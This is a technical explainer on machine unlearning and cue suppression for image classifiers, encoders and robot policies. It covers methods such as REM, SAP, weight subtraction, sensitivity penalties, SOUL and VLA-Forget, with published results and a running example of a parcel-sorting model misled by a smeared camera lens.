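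Gradient ascent did better than earlier studies would suggest. Here it had the same stopping rule as NPO, and the recorded labels were wrong, so it was right to move the model away from them. On photographs of house numbers, with a different network design, it healed 80.3%, compared with 84.7% for REM and 65.3% for retraining.

Results differ widely between faults, which the averages don't show. The next table gives REM's results on the half-size ResNet-9 for each fault, with the healed score multiplied by accuracy on clean pictures. A model that healed everything would score about 90.

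| Fault | Before unlearning | 10% found | 50% found | 100% found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels | 45.0 | 58.0 | 68.3 | 77.2 |
| Two swapped classes | 36.8 | 41.4 | 62.6 | 74.3 |
| Trigger | 13.4 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 |

Given 100 of the 1,000 flawed pictures, REM removed the trigger's effect almost completely, without the loss of accuracy that SSD causes. For the swapped classes, unlearning achieved very little when only 10% of the flawed pictures were known. If a lens mark behaves like a trigger, REM should be able to remove its effect using a small sample of the marked pictures, but nobody seems to have tried.

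Redirection, the new idea in REM, accounts for only part of the method's improvement over NPO alone. Most of it seems to come from combining removal with repair. When Schoepf and colleagues kept NPO but replaced redirection with ordinary fine-tuning, they healed 77.3% of the flawed pictures, compared with 81.2% for the full method.

Schoepf and colleagues also found that when training pictures were mislabelled at random, the healed score had almost no relation to accuracy on unseen pictures, and 1,000 flawed pictures barely affected clean accuracy. When the flawed pictures shared a trigger, the relation was close to linear. Removing a few scattered mislabels may therefore not be worth the effort, but the same number of pictures with a shared mark can matter a lot.

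### Starting from examples that are probably correct

When wrong labels are common and scattered, it can be easier to find correctly labelled examples. Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) do this in *SAP* (Scaled Activation Projection), which needs no forget set. They take the 1,000 training pictures with the lowest loss and assume their labels are correct. They reason that a network memorises wrong labels through internal activity that correctly labelled pictures don't produce, so suppressing this activity should weaken the memorised mistakes.

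At each layer, SAP records the numbers that enter the layer for the trusted pictures. A singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, then finds the independent directions in which these numbers vary. If direction j accounts for a share vⱼ of the total, SAP keeps the fraction

kⱼ = αvⱼ / ((α − 1)vⱼ + 1)

of any signal along it. The engineer chooses α, and Kodge and colleagues found that 30,000 worked well throughout their tests with artificial noise. With that value, SAP keeps 99.7% of the signal in a direction that accounts for 1% of the variation, 23% if it accounts for 0.001%, and 3% if it accounts for 0.0001%.

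Let U be the matrix whose columns are the directions and K the diagonal matrix of the fractions kⱼ. SAP replaces the layer's weights W with

W U K Uᵀ.

From then on, the layer largely filters out activity that the trusted pictures don't produce. The method changes the weights once, with no further training. The table gives percentage accuracy on test pictures.

| Data | Network | Wrong labels | Before | After SAP | Trained on correct labels only |
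|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 25%, added at random | 79.5 | 85.5 | 92.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 25%, added at random | 54.8 | 58.7 | 71.0 |
| Mini-WebVision | InceptionResNetV2 | Real | 63.8 | 64.7 | Not tested |
| Clothing1M | ResNet50 | Real | 67.5 | 69.6 | Not tested |
| Clothing1M | Vision transformer | Real | 69.1 | 71.4 | Not tested |

SAP recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about a quarter on CIFAR-100. The gains on real label noise are smaller, at 0.9 to 2.3 percentage points, but they didn't require anyone to identify any wrong labels. SSD left accuracy unchanged in the same CIFAR-10 test, as one would expect for a fault of low regularity.

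If a company can retrain its model, MentorMix, a training method designed to tolerate wrong labels, is a better option than SAP alone. It reached 89.6% accuracy on the same noisy CIFAR-10 data, four points more than the ordinary model edited with SAP. Applying SAP to the MentorMix model added another 0.9 points.

SAP is probably a poor choice for the smeared lens. Wrongly labelled smeared pictures can have a low loss, so some could end up among the trusted examples, and SAP would then protect the activity it should suppress. People could check the 1,000 pictures by hand, but SAP's effect on a shared mark would still be unknown, because its tests covered only label noise.

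### When the training data are gone

Sometimes a company has a faulty model and no longer has the data behind it. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, handle this by making new flawed examples. They fine-tune the model on these, which makes the fault worse, and then move the weights the opposite way:

θ_new = θ − α(θ_worse − θ).

The difference in brackets is the change that learning more of the fault produced, and α sets how much of it to subtract. For a trigger, they increase α until at most 1% of the new flawed pictures still get the attacker's label. For wrong labels, they choose the α at which pictures with similar internal representations most often get the same prediction, which requires no correct labels.

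The method scored an average of 90.3 on CLIP image encoders fine-tuned with a planted trigger, using a measure that combines accuracy with resistance to the trigger. Training without the flawed data scored 94.5, Potion scored 54.5, and fine-tuning on clean pictures scored 0 because the trigger still worked every time. With random or systematic wrong labels, the method recovered an average of 69% of the lost accuracy.

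The parcel company could try this by photographing undamaged parcels through a smeared lens, labelling the pictures "damaged", fine-tuning the model on them and subtracting the resulting change in its weights. It would need to know what the fault was, but not which original pictures caused it.

Ordinary fine-tuning worked better than subtraction on real label noise. On Clothing1M, Mozafari and colleagues raised accuracy from 66.4% to 69.3% by subtraction, using 1,000 pictures with random labels. Fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures with cleaner labels raised it to 71.6%. In their main experiments, SAP also did worse than fine-tuning, perhaps because it had to use new pictures instead of the training pictures with the lowest loss. Fine-tuning did nothing against the trigger, but it is a sensible first option for scattered errors if a company can pay people to label 1,000 pictures carefully.

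### Larger pictures and other tasks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that assign one label to a whole image, and much of it from images 32 pixels wide. *Don't Break the Boundary* (2026) describes all existing unlearning techniques as "classification-centric". Searches in early December 2026 found no study that removed partly discovered flaws from an object detector, a driving system or a segmentation model, which labels every pixel.

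The most closely related segmentation studies address an easier problem, in which the whole forget set is known. *To forget is to preserve* (2026) removes all the scans of chosen patients from a model that segments three-dimensional medical images. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) makes a model stop marking people in everyday photographs. It compares its method with SSD and several others, and reports that some of them left traces of the forgotten class or damaged the rest of the output. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) removes the class "car" while the model still marks people.

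Even less research covers driving. *Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) makes a model stop recognising drawings of vehicles, such as those on billboards, while it still recognises real ones. No public driving dataset labels such drawings, so the test used a general collection of photographs, paintings and sketches. The roadmap *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving System* (2025) lists unlearning as an open opportunity. It predicts that preserving performance will be particularly difficult because one driving model has to handle many tasks. SSD's loss of nine percentage points on CIFAR-10 would be a serious problem for a driving model.

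The finding most likely to carry over is that a few undiscovered flawed examples can bring back a regular fault. This effect depends on the remaining examples agreeing with one another, which they could also do with larger pictures or more than one label. Goel and colleagues saw the same pattern on the tissue scans, where retraining did poorly until they had revealed most of the flawed scans, while SSD worked when they had revealed only a few.

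It is harder to predict how well a particular edit will work. Edits may work better in systems that start from a pretrained network, as many practical ones do. The subtraction method recovered 69% of the lost accuracy in pretrained CLIP models and 35% in networks trained from scratch, but the two sets of tests also differed in other ways.

Deciding what to forget is also a problem in detection and segmentation, where a street scene may have 20 correctly labelled objects and one wrong box. Gradient ascent on the whole image would train the detector to do worse on all 21 labels, and SSD would measure which weights matter to the 20 good labels as well as the bad one. The forget set would therefore have to consist of individual boxes or regions, which take more work to find than flawed images.

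## Removing a learned cue without knowing which examples taught it

Even if the parcel company has no mislabelled pictures for the model to forget, it knows that the cue is a smear and can photograph as many parcels as it likes with and without one. It can use those pictures to look for the signal inside the model that responds to a smear, and suppress it.

Searching the training data for the pictures that taught a cue might not work. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10 and left the labels correct. A detector that looks for outliers in a network's internal activity did barely better than guessing at finding the marked pictures. When they instead put the patch on pictures of other things and relabelled those "aeroplane", the same detector found them perfectly (AUROC 1.0). An aeroplane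 with a patch still resembles other aeroplanes in most respects, so it is harder to detect than a lorry labelled "aeroplane".

"Finding and Removing Clever Hans" is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. To find unknown cues of this kind, Anders and colleagues compute a heatmap for each picture, showing which pixels influenced the model's answer most, and group similar heatmaps. If one group is clearly distinct from the rest, the model may be using a different cue for those pictures. In ImageNet, this method found watermarks on pictures of cartons and garbage trucks. People still have to judge whether a group reveals a fault. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups contained good pictures of trunks, and only the third showed a fault, which was that the model relied on bare upper bodies.

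### Estimating a direction for the cue

Each layer of a network represents a picture as a list of numbers, the activations a. In Class Artifact Compensation, Anders and colleagues assume that a cue shifts these numbers in roughly the same direction whatever the picture shows. To estimate the direction, engineers train a linear classifier to tell the activations of pictures with the cue from those of pictures without it. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, give the direction v.

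This estimate can be very inaccurate. Suppose one activation responds to both smears and lighting, and another responds only to lighting. The classifier can cancel out the lighting by subtracting the second activation from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But a smear changes only the first activation, so the smear's true direction is (1, 0). Removing the classifier's direction would change the smear's effect from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), which later layers could still use.

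Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024), in *From Hope to Safety*, avoid this with a different estimate,

h = Σ (a − ā)(t − t̄), summed over the pictures,

where t is 1 for a picture with the cue and 0 for one without, and the bars mark averages. This direction points from the average activations of the clean pictures to those of the marked ones. In tests with cues that they had added themselves, it matched the true average change with a score of over 90%, compared with less than 60% for the usual classifiers.

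Neither estimate can separate the cue from other features that often appear with it. Anders and colleagues tried to suppress a model's use of shirt collars as a sign of a male face. The model also came to rely less on uncovered ears, apparently because the pictures used for the estimate often showed both. The parcel company would have the same problem if it used its original pictures. Most of the smeared ones show damaged parcels, so the direction would include some real damage. Photographing each parcel through both a clean lens and a smeared one should avoid this.

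### Stopping the model from using it

The quickest remedy, called projection, adds a step after the chosen layer that replaces the activations a with

a − (v · (a − z)) v,

where z is the average for clean pictures. If clean pictures average 1 along v and a smeared picture has 5, the step subtracts 4. It leaves everything at right angles to v alone. But a clean picture with 1.3 along v also loses 0.3, so any useful information in that direction goes too. Projection needs no training, and Anders and colleagues describe it as suppression, not true unlearning, because the later layers never get a chance to adapt.

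The other version does retrain the later layers. It adds the cue's signal to a random share of the training pictures in every class, using nearly the same formula in reverse, with z as the average for marked pictures. The signal then no longer predicts the label, so the later layers should stop relying on it. The layers up to the point where the signal is added stay frozen, because training them further could change the direction.

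Dreyer and colleagues penalise the model's sensitivity directly. During a short period of further training, they minimise

ordinary loss + λ (h · ∇f)²,

where f is the model's output and ∇f is its gradient with respect to the activations. The product h · ∇f measures how much the output changes when the activations move slightly along the cue's direction, and λ sets how heavily the change counts. In their tests with one network, VGG-16, this made training about 20% slower.

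The table shows some of their results. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on clean pictures, then on pictures with the cue. They added three of the cues themselves. They brightened X-rays of hands in one class, hid a message in the pixel values of skin pictures in one class, and stamped a time on ImageNet pictures of one kind of fish. The collars were already in a collection of celebrity portraits, where models had learned to take a collar as a sign that the hair isn't blond.

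| Cue | Network | No correction | Projection | Cue added in all classes | Sensitivity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | VGG-16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Brightness | EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 / 44.3 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| Hidden message | VGG-16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| Hidden message | EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
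| Timestamp | VGG-16 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| Timestamp | EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9 / 53.2 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
| Collar | VGG-16 | 93.7 / 82.8 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| Collar | EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6 / 58.3 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 96.7 / 60.6 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

In all twelve combinations of cue and network tested, the penalty raised accuracy on pictures with the cue by 10 to 28 percentage points and lowered it by at most 5.5 points on clean ones. Projection is much less predictable. It worked almost as well as the penalty on the brighter X-rays with one network, but ruined another network's performance on the skin pictures. The brightness test is most like a smeared lens, because the change covers the whole picture and has no outline a person could mark.

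The penalty can also be limited to chosen classes. A timestamp shouldn't count as evidence of a fish, but similar digits help the model recognise a digital clock. Projection and the added cue both lowered accuracy on clocks and other classes that share features with timestamps. When Dreyer and colleagues applied the penalty only to the fish class, accuracy on those other classes stayed about the same.

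This kind of correction is easy to overrate. In a collection of skin pictures, colourful plasters appear only beside one benign type of lesion, so a model may take a plaster as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Anders and colleagues added their estimated plaster direction to the activations of every picture, which cut the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11. Removing the direction by projection raised it to about 0.96. But this was the same direction they had just added, so the test would have gone well even if the direction had little to do with plasters. Their heatmaps are better evidence because, in the examples they give, the corrected model relies less on real plasters and more on the lesion.

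The choice of layer also matters. Anders and colleagues removed simple marks, such as a border, most cleanly at early layers, and more complex ones, such as a mannequin's head, at later layers. A smear is probably more like the simple marks. Dreyer and colleagues always used the last convolutional layer and say that how to choose the best layer is still an open question.

### Making an encoder less sensitive to the camera

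Encoders pick up camera traces because those traces correlate with what the pictures show. Stojnić and colleagues tested two remedies that don't require knowing which pictures created the correlation.

One method alters the pictures at random during training. Blurring them made a ResNet50 noticeably less sensitive to compression and resizing, but hardly affected its sensitivity to the camera. Combining blur with random colour changes and conversion to greyscale greatly reduced both kinds of sensitivity.

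The other remedy works on a finished encoder. It adds a linear layer that transforms the embedding, and trains this layer against a classifier that tries to predict the picture's JPEG setting. The labels come free, since Stojnić and colleagues saved the pictures again at settings they chose. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The classifier learns to predict the setting from the transformed embeddings, while the added layer stays fixed.
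2. The classifier stays fixed, and the added layer learns to make it give every setting the same probability. Two further terms in the loss keep each embedding close to the original and push apart the embeddings of pictures that share a setting.

They repeat this ten times. The table gives the results for a ResNet50 trained on the original ImageNet. The first four rows show how often a probe identifies a trace, in per cent. The next three show how much the trace interferes with recognising what is in the picture, in percentage points.

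| Measure | No remedy | Altered training pictures | Added layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting identified | 37.3 | 30.7 | 31.2 | 24.7 |
| Resizing identified | 63.4 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 46.9 |
| Camera maker identified | 23.8 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 18.9 |
| Lens aperture identified | 11.9 | 11.1 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Interference from compression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Interference from resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
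| Interference from camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures (%) | 78.2 | 77.3 | 77.2 | 76.5 |

The added layer was trained without labels for resizing or cameras, yet it made the model less sensitive to both. Together, the two remedies almost eliminated the interference from compression but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The traces remained, since the probe still identified the JPEG setting 24.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% by guessing.

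Stojnić and colleagues also ran tests on pictures unlike those in the training data. Altering the training pictures raised the ResNet50's accuracy from 44.2% to 45.0% on digitally corrupted photographs, from 34.5% to 37.7% on paintings, cartoons and similar renditions, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Training on greyscale pictures probably helps with sketches anyway, so reduced reliance on camera traces may not explain the whole improvement. The added layer improved many encoders on these tests, especially those that had been most sensitive to camera traces, but it sometimes made less sensitive ones worse, including DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. It therefore makes sense to measure an encoder's sensitivity before trying to correct it.

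For the parcel model, the company could train the added layer against a classifier that predicts whether a picture has a smear. The experiments covered only compression, so it's unclear how well this would work for smears.

### A robot that acts as if it had grasped the object

A robot arm with a fault of this kind may close its gripper in empty air, carry nothing across the table and open the gripper over the plate. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, call this state hallucination, because the policy continues as though it had reached a state it never reached. Their method, SOUL, looks for the internal signals that accompany this behaviour and trains the policy to reduce them. It needs recordings of the robot's successes and failures, but not the demonstrations the robot learned from.

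SOUL finds the signals with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents activations as a combination of a few features. An encoder turns the activations for one patch of the camera image into 4,096 numbers, one per feature, and keeps only the 100 largest. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the original activations from those 100. Because so few features are active at once, each tends to correspond to something more specific than a single activation does.

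Lee and colleagues compute each feature's average activation in each region of the scene, such as the gripper or the target object. They take its peak during each run and average the peaks over runs with the same outcome. Let H be this average for failures with a hallucination, N for other failures, and C for successes without a hallucination. The association with hallucination is then

H − (C + N) / 2,

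and the association with success is

C − (H + N) / 2.

The score for choosing what to suppress is the first score plus H − N, minus the second score, which simplifies to 2.5H − 1.5C − N. A feature with H = 0.8, C = 0.1 and N = 0.2 scores 1.65. If N were also 0.8, the score would drop to 1.05, because the feature would then be a sign of failure in general. The five highest-scoring pairs of feature and region become the targets to forget, and the five pairs most associated with success become the targets to retain.

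The policy then trains to minimise

(average of z² over the forget targets) − λ (average of z over the retain targets),

where z is a feature's activation in its region. The first average uses failures with a hallucination and the second uses clean successes. The autoencoder stays fixed, and training adjusts a small set of weights added to the policy.

Lee and colleagues tested two policies on simulated pick-and-place tasks. OpenVLA ran in altered LIBERO scenes, and π0.5 ran in RoboCasa kitchens. The figures are percentages of runs.

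| Policy | Version | With a hallucination | Successful | Successful without a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Original | 70.0 | 26.0 | 16.0 |
| OpenVLA | Gradient ascent | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | SOUL | 44.0 | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| π0.5 | Original | 40.0 | 41.9 | 39.0 |
| π0.5 | Gradient ascent | 60.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| π0.5 | SOUL | 22.9 | 54.3 | 52.4 |

SOUL's main reported results are a 21.7-point fall in hallucinations and a 22.1-point rise in success. It also reportedly preserved 89% of earlier good behaviour, but that figure averages the share of successful runs preserved with the share of hallucination-free steps preserved, so it doesn't mean that the robot kept 89% of its successes. SOUL turned 40% of previously failed runs into successes. On a real robot arm, success without a hallucination rose by 20 points, but the test split only 50 runs between the two policies,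 so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Gradient ascent on the failed runs ruined both policies, as expected from its record elsewhere. It is a weak baseline, but it is the only other edit in these comparisons. Ordinary fine-tuning on the robot's successful runs would have been a more useful comparison, since fine-tuning on good demonstrations was enough to repair π0.5 in the cup experiment. Lee and colleagues do show that SOUL does more than reinforce success, since removing the retain term only lowered the average success rate across the two policies from 56.2% to 55.2%.

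Lee and colleagues found that hallucinations remained in fewer runs when they chose features region by region (33.5%) than when they chose them by their activity over the whole image (45.8%).

Engineers could adapt the scores to the cup-fetching robot by comparing runs that end at the wrong cup with runs that end at the right one. But the highest-scoring feature might represent a red cup. Suppressing it could stop the wrong reach and also leave the robot unable to find the red cup when someone asks for it.

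### Choosing examples by the cue they contain

One can also keep the familiar edits, such as gradient ascent and NPO, and build the forget set around the cue. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about pictures and sometimes report an object because the background suggests it. Its method, PURGE, has three ways of sorting pictures:

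- **By content:** pictures of the object without its usual background go in the retain set, and pictures of the background without the object go in the forget set. Pictures with both are left for testing.
- **By cutting out the object:** the object alone goes in the retain set and the remaining background in the forget set.
- **By the model's answers:** correct answers go in the retain set and mistakes in the forget set.

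Sorting by content gave the best results in most tests. The edit then lowers the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether a background-only picture contains the object. The only other answer is "no", so this in effect teaches the correct answer. The forget set here consists of counterexamples to the shortcut, which need not have been in the original training data. For the parcel model, the equivalent would be pictures of undamaged parcels taken through a smeared lens.

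One test used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds usually appear over water and land birds over land. Before the edit, CLIP correctly classified only 44.9% of pictures in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. PURGE raised this to 79.6% and left average accuracy unchanged at about 91%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 77.1% on the worst combination, but average accuracy fell to 81.3%. Another test used pictures that showed an object's usual surroundings without the object. The unedited model reported the object in 56% to 65% of these pictures, and the edited versions did so in 12% to 23%.

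Unlearning the examples that contain the cue is riskier when their labels are correct. Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025), in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, put a red square in the corner of half the bird pictures in CIFAR-10 and then tried to unlearn those pictures. Retraining without them lowered test accuracy from 85.5% to 75.7%, and the retrained model recognised only 14.1% of the birds with a red square. They count the 14.1% as a success because they treat those pictures as data to forget, but it is a failure for anyone repairing a fault, because the model should still recognise those birds.

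Some of the edits strengthened the bias they were meant to remove. Aylapuram and colleagues measured the bias as the gap between groups of pictures in how often the model gives a particular answer. Training a small set of added weights narrowed the gap by 30%, but gradient ascent widened it by 9%. Fine-tuning on copies with the square masked widened it by 35%, and the researchers suggest that the absence of a square had become a new cue. A company that cleaned up only its pictures of damaged parcels could make the same mistake.

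Another experiment tested a model that judges whether people in portraits are smiling, using data in which far more of the smiling faces are women's than men's. Gradient ascent closed 97% of the gap between men and women and got the best combined score of any method. But accuracy fell from 94.2% to 50.9%, which is about chance. Random guessing produces no gap between groups, so a smaller gap is an improvement only if the model remains accurate.

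### When the cue is useful

At the returns desk, a smear is real evidence of damage, so a model that ignores smears will miss more damaged parcels there. The company could instead give the model the camera's location as a separate input, which would keep the information without tying it to dirt on a lens.

Other cues have similar uses. Stojnić and colleagues found that encoders that are highly sensitive to compression are better at telling computer-generated pictures from photographs. In three tests, PURGE turned fewer than 1% of answers from right to wrong. Most of these mistakes involved small, distant or partly hidden objects, where the surroundings would have helped. According to the paper, the method may work less well when an object and its background are hard to separate.

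Suppressing a cue also doesn't explain where it came from. *Partition-Aware Unlearning* does not claim to identify a unique cause for the associations it removes, and SOUL could reduce hallucinations regardless of what taught the policy to hallucinate. If the company trains its next model on the same pictures, the fault will probably come back. Engineers might be able to find the source by ranking the training pictures by their activation along the estimated direction and checking whether the top-ranked ones share a camera or a label.

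### Repairing the picture instead

If engineers already know about a lens defect, it may be simpler to restore each picture before it reaches the model than to change the model. Gu and colleagues' formula for this requires a few photographs of a checkerboard and some arithmetic. Engineers who can reach the camera can also clean the lens.

Research on lens flare, the streaks and haze that bright lights cause, suggests that restoration can help. *FlareX* (2025) shows street scenes in which a detector missed bicycles and motorcycles behind the flare but found them once software had removed the flare. These are selected examples, though. *DFDNet* (2025) reports better detection at night, but its network sometimes mistakes small light sources for reflections and erases them, which could be dangerous in a car. According to *LightsOut* (2025), removal tends to fail when the whole picture is bright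 or the flare covers much of it.

Restoring a picture can also make it look better to people but harder for a model to recognise. In one face recognition example from *Restore What Matters* (2026), the restored image looked better but had a lower similarity score. In another, restoration added artefacts that pushed the right person well down the list of matches. The company should therefore judge a restoration method by how well the model sorts the restored parcels.

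Knowing the exact defect should help. *RMR-P* (2026) describes a network for road pictures that receives a record of how each picture was degraded and can give that record less weight if it doesn't fit the picture. For a smeared lens, the measured a and b could serve as the record. Without such measurements, engineers have to train on simulated damage, and *Degradation-based augmented training for robust individual animal re-identification* (2026) cautions that simple simulations don't reproduce the severe and complex distortions in real pictures.

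Another option is to adapt the model to poor pictures. *CLEAR* (2026) reports 64.25% accuracy on dirty-lens pictures for a multimodal model adapted to degraded images, compared with 58.94% for the original model. Discarding poor pictures is less useful than its reported accuracy may suggest. *Filtering-out poor-quality images for data preparation* (2026) reports 95.2% accuracy on blurred pictures after filtering, higher than with any denoising method tested. But the filter also removed poor pictures from the test data, which made the test easier, and a parcel sorter has to handle every parcel, even when the picture is poor.

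Restoring the pictures from one camera leaves the shortcut in the model. The shortcut will have no effect as long as the restoration removes every visible trace of the smear, but the model will start rejecting sound parcels again when a lens nobody has measured gets dirty.

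## Editing a robot policy that has learned a wrong behaviour

If a robot sees both cups clearly but still wrongly takes the red one, engineers have to change its policy, because restoring the camera image won't help. In a vision-language-action model, the fault could be in several places.

OpenVLA, an open model with about seven billion weights, has a typical structure. Ranjan and Polyzou write it as

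action = D(P(E(o)), s),

where o is the camera image, s is the instruction and E is the image encoder. The projector P, a small network, converts the encoder's output into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model D combines them with the instruction and outputs the action as a series of tokens, each of which stands for a narrow range of movement.

Suppose the robot takes the red cup when someone asks for the blue one. The encoder may represent the two cups too similarly for later parts of the model to distinguish them. Or it may separate them, but the model wrongly links the words "blue cup" to the red cup's features. Or the model may identify the blue cup correctly, but the part that produces actions reaches for the red cup's position out of habit. Ranjan and Polyzou argue that editing one part may therefore fail. The habit can remain after the visual signal is weakened,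 and if only the habit is weakened, the misleading visual signal can still trigger some other movement.

Robots seem to have faults of all these kinds. In a test in *APT* (2026), π0.5 failed all 20 trials of a task in which it had to clear clutter, grasp an object and put it in a container. Every failure involved language. In 12 trials the robot did the wrong part of the task or switched parts at the wrong time, and in eight it misidentified the object the instruction meant. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) gives an example of pure habit. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the policy still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

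Choosing the wrong object is not the most common way for a robot policy to fail. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) attributes 32% of failures to poor alignment before or during the grasp, 10% to not following the instruction, 9% to perception errors and 6% to misread language. These categories are based on watching robots, so they can guide a search for the fault in the network but can't locate it.

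The source of a wrong behaviour is easier to locate when the robot's parts are separate programs. *FIT-MAC* (2026) describes a robot in which one model picks the target and another program moves the arm. When asked for the bowl next to the cookie box, the model chose the bowl next to the ramekin, and the arm grasped that bowl without difficulty. In another run, the model chose correctly but the gripper kept missing. OpenVLA has no intermediate choice of target that an engineer could read.

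### VLA-Forget: choosing what to change

Ranjan and Polyzou's method, VLA-Forget, edits all three parts in turn without first finding out which is at fault. It starts from three sets of examples. In the cup example, the forget set would contain recordings that pair the words "blue cup" with a reach for the red one. The retain set contains behaviour to keep. The boundary set contains examples that resemble the forget set in layout, objects or wording but call for no change, such as "Pick up the red cup" in the same scene. Engineers build the boundary set by finding the retained examples most similar to each example in the forget set.

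The method then chooses a few layers to edit. Let w be the weights of a layer, g_F the gradient of the loss on the forget set with respect to them, and g_R the same for the retain set. In the encoder and the projector, each layer gets the score

(‖g_F‖ / ‖w‖) · (1 − cos(g_F, g_R))^α.

The double bars mean length, and the cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The edit raises the loss on the forget set by moving the weights along g_F. If g_R points the same way, the loss on the retain set rises too, so the second factor keeps the score low.

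Suppose α is 1 and two layers each have weights of length 10 and a forget gradient of length 2. If the cosine is 0.9 in the first layer and −0.2 in the second, the scores are 0.02 and 0.24. The second layer, with a score twelve times as high, is the better one to edit because changing it should not harm the retained behaviour.

For the upper layers of the language model, the score is

‖g_F‖ / ‖g_R‖.

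This measure ignores direction and only compares how much a layer matters to the forget set with how much it matters to the retain set. It resembles the ratio that SSD uses to select single weights, but applies to whole layers. (Both formulas also include a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero.) In the experiments, Ranjan and Polyzou selected two layers or modules in the encoder, two in the projector and three or four in the language model.

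### The combined loss

VLA-Forget minimises

retain loss + λ₁ · feature loss − λ₂ · forget loss − λ₃ · mismatch loss.

| Term | What it measures | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retain loss | Error on the retain set, plus any shift in the output probabilities there | Keeps the other behaviour |
| Feature loss | Change in the outputs of the encoder and projector on the retain and boundary sets | Keeps the robot's view of other objects |
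| Forget loss | Error on the forget set | Makes the faulty action less likely |
| Mismatch loss | Difference between the edited and original output probabilities on the forget set | Pushes the policy away from its old response |

The minus sign in front of the forget loss makes this method gradient ascent, with more safeguards than usual. As with plain ascent, neither of the last two terms contains the right action, so a reach for the blue cup scores no better on them than a reach for the wall. The policy has to learn the correct movement from the retain set. In an appendix, Ranjan and Polyzou describe pairing each forgotten example with its nearest retained counterpart, which could supply a better action, but their formula for the mismatch loss doesn't use the counterpart.

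The edit has three stages:

1. Train the chosen encoder layers, to weaken the visual trigger.
2. Train the chosen projector layers, to break the false link between image and words.
3. Train the chosen layers of the language model, to suppress what remains of the habit. If the policy still hasn't forgotten enough, add the layer with the next-highest score and continue.

Each stage trains only small sets of added weights, called adapters, and leaves the original weights unchanged, so an engineer can undo the edit by removing the adapters.

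The boundary set seems to offer less protection than its purpose suggests. It enters the loss only through the outputs of the encoder and projector, which are frozen by the third stage. The feature loss is then constant and doesn't affect training, so while VLA-Forget changes the language model, nothing in the formula protects "pick up the red cup" unless that example is also in the retain set.

### When the gradients conflict

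The retain and forget terms often ask for opposite changes to the same weights. VLA-Forget handles this with PCGrad, a standard technique. If two gradients a and b point in partly opposite directions, so that a · b is negative, PCGrad replaces a with

a − (a · b / ‖b‖²) b,

which removes the part of a that works against b. It does the same for b, then adds the results.

Suppose the retain term would change two weights by (2, 0) and the forget term would change them by (−1, 1). Adding these changes gives (1, 1), which is at right angles to (−1, 1), so a small step in that direction makes no progress on forgetting. PCGrad turns the retain change into (1, 1) and the forget change into (0, 1). A small step along their sum, (1, 2), makes progress on both retaining and forgetting.

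In Ranjan and Polyzou's tests, leaving out PCGrad lowered task success from 78% to 73%, and training all three parts at once lowered it to 74%. Turning off early stopping lowered it most, to 66%.

### How well VLA-Forget worked

The table gives the results for OpenVLA. The first four columns of figures come from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot recordings, and the last from PushT, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. SalUn changes only the weights most important to the forget set. Violations are runs with a forbidden action, which can include moving towards the wrong object.

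| Method | Forgetting score | Accuracy lost on retained actions (points) | Task success (%) | Violations (%) | Task success on PushT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78 | 28 | 68 | 17 | 55 |
| SalUn | 89 | 26 | 71 | 12 | 60 |
| Gradient ascent | 93 | 45 | 40 | 5 | 22 |
| NPO | 90 | 23 | 74 | 8 | 65 |
| VLA-Forget | 93 | 21 | 78 | 5 | 69 |

On Open X-Embodiment, gradient ascent matched VLA-Forget on forgetting but had about half its task success, so the forgetting score alone would not distinguish the two methods. On PushT, gradient ascent had less than a third of VLA-Forget's task success.

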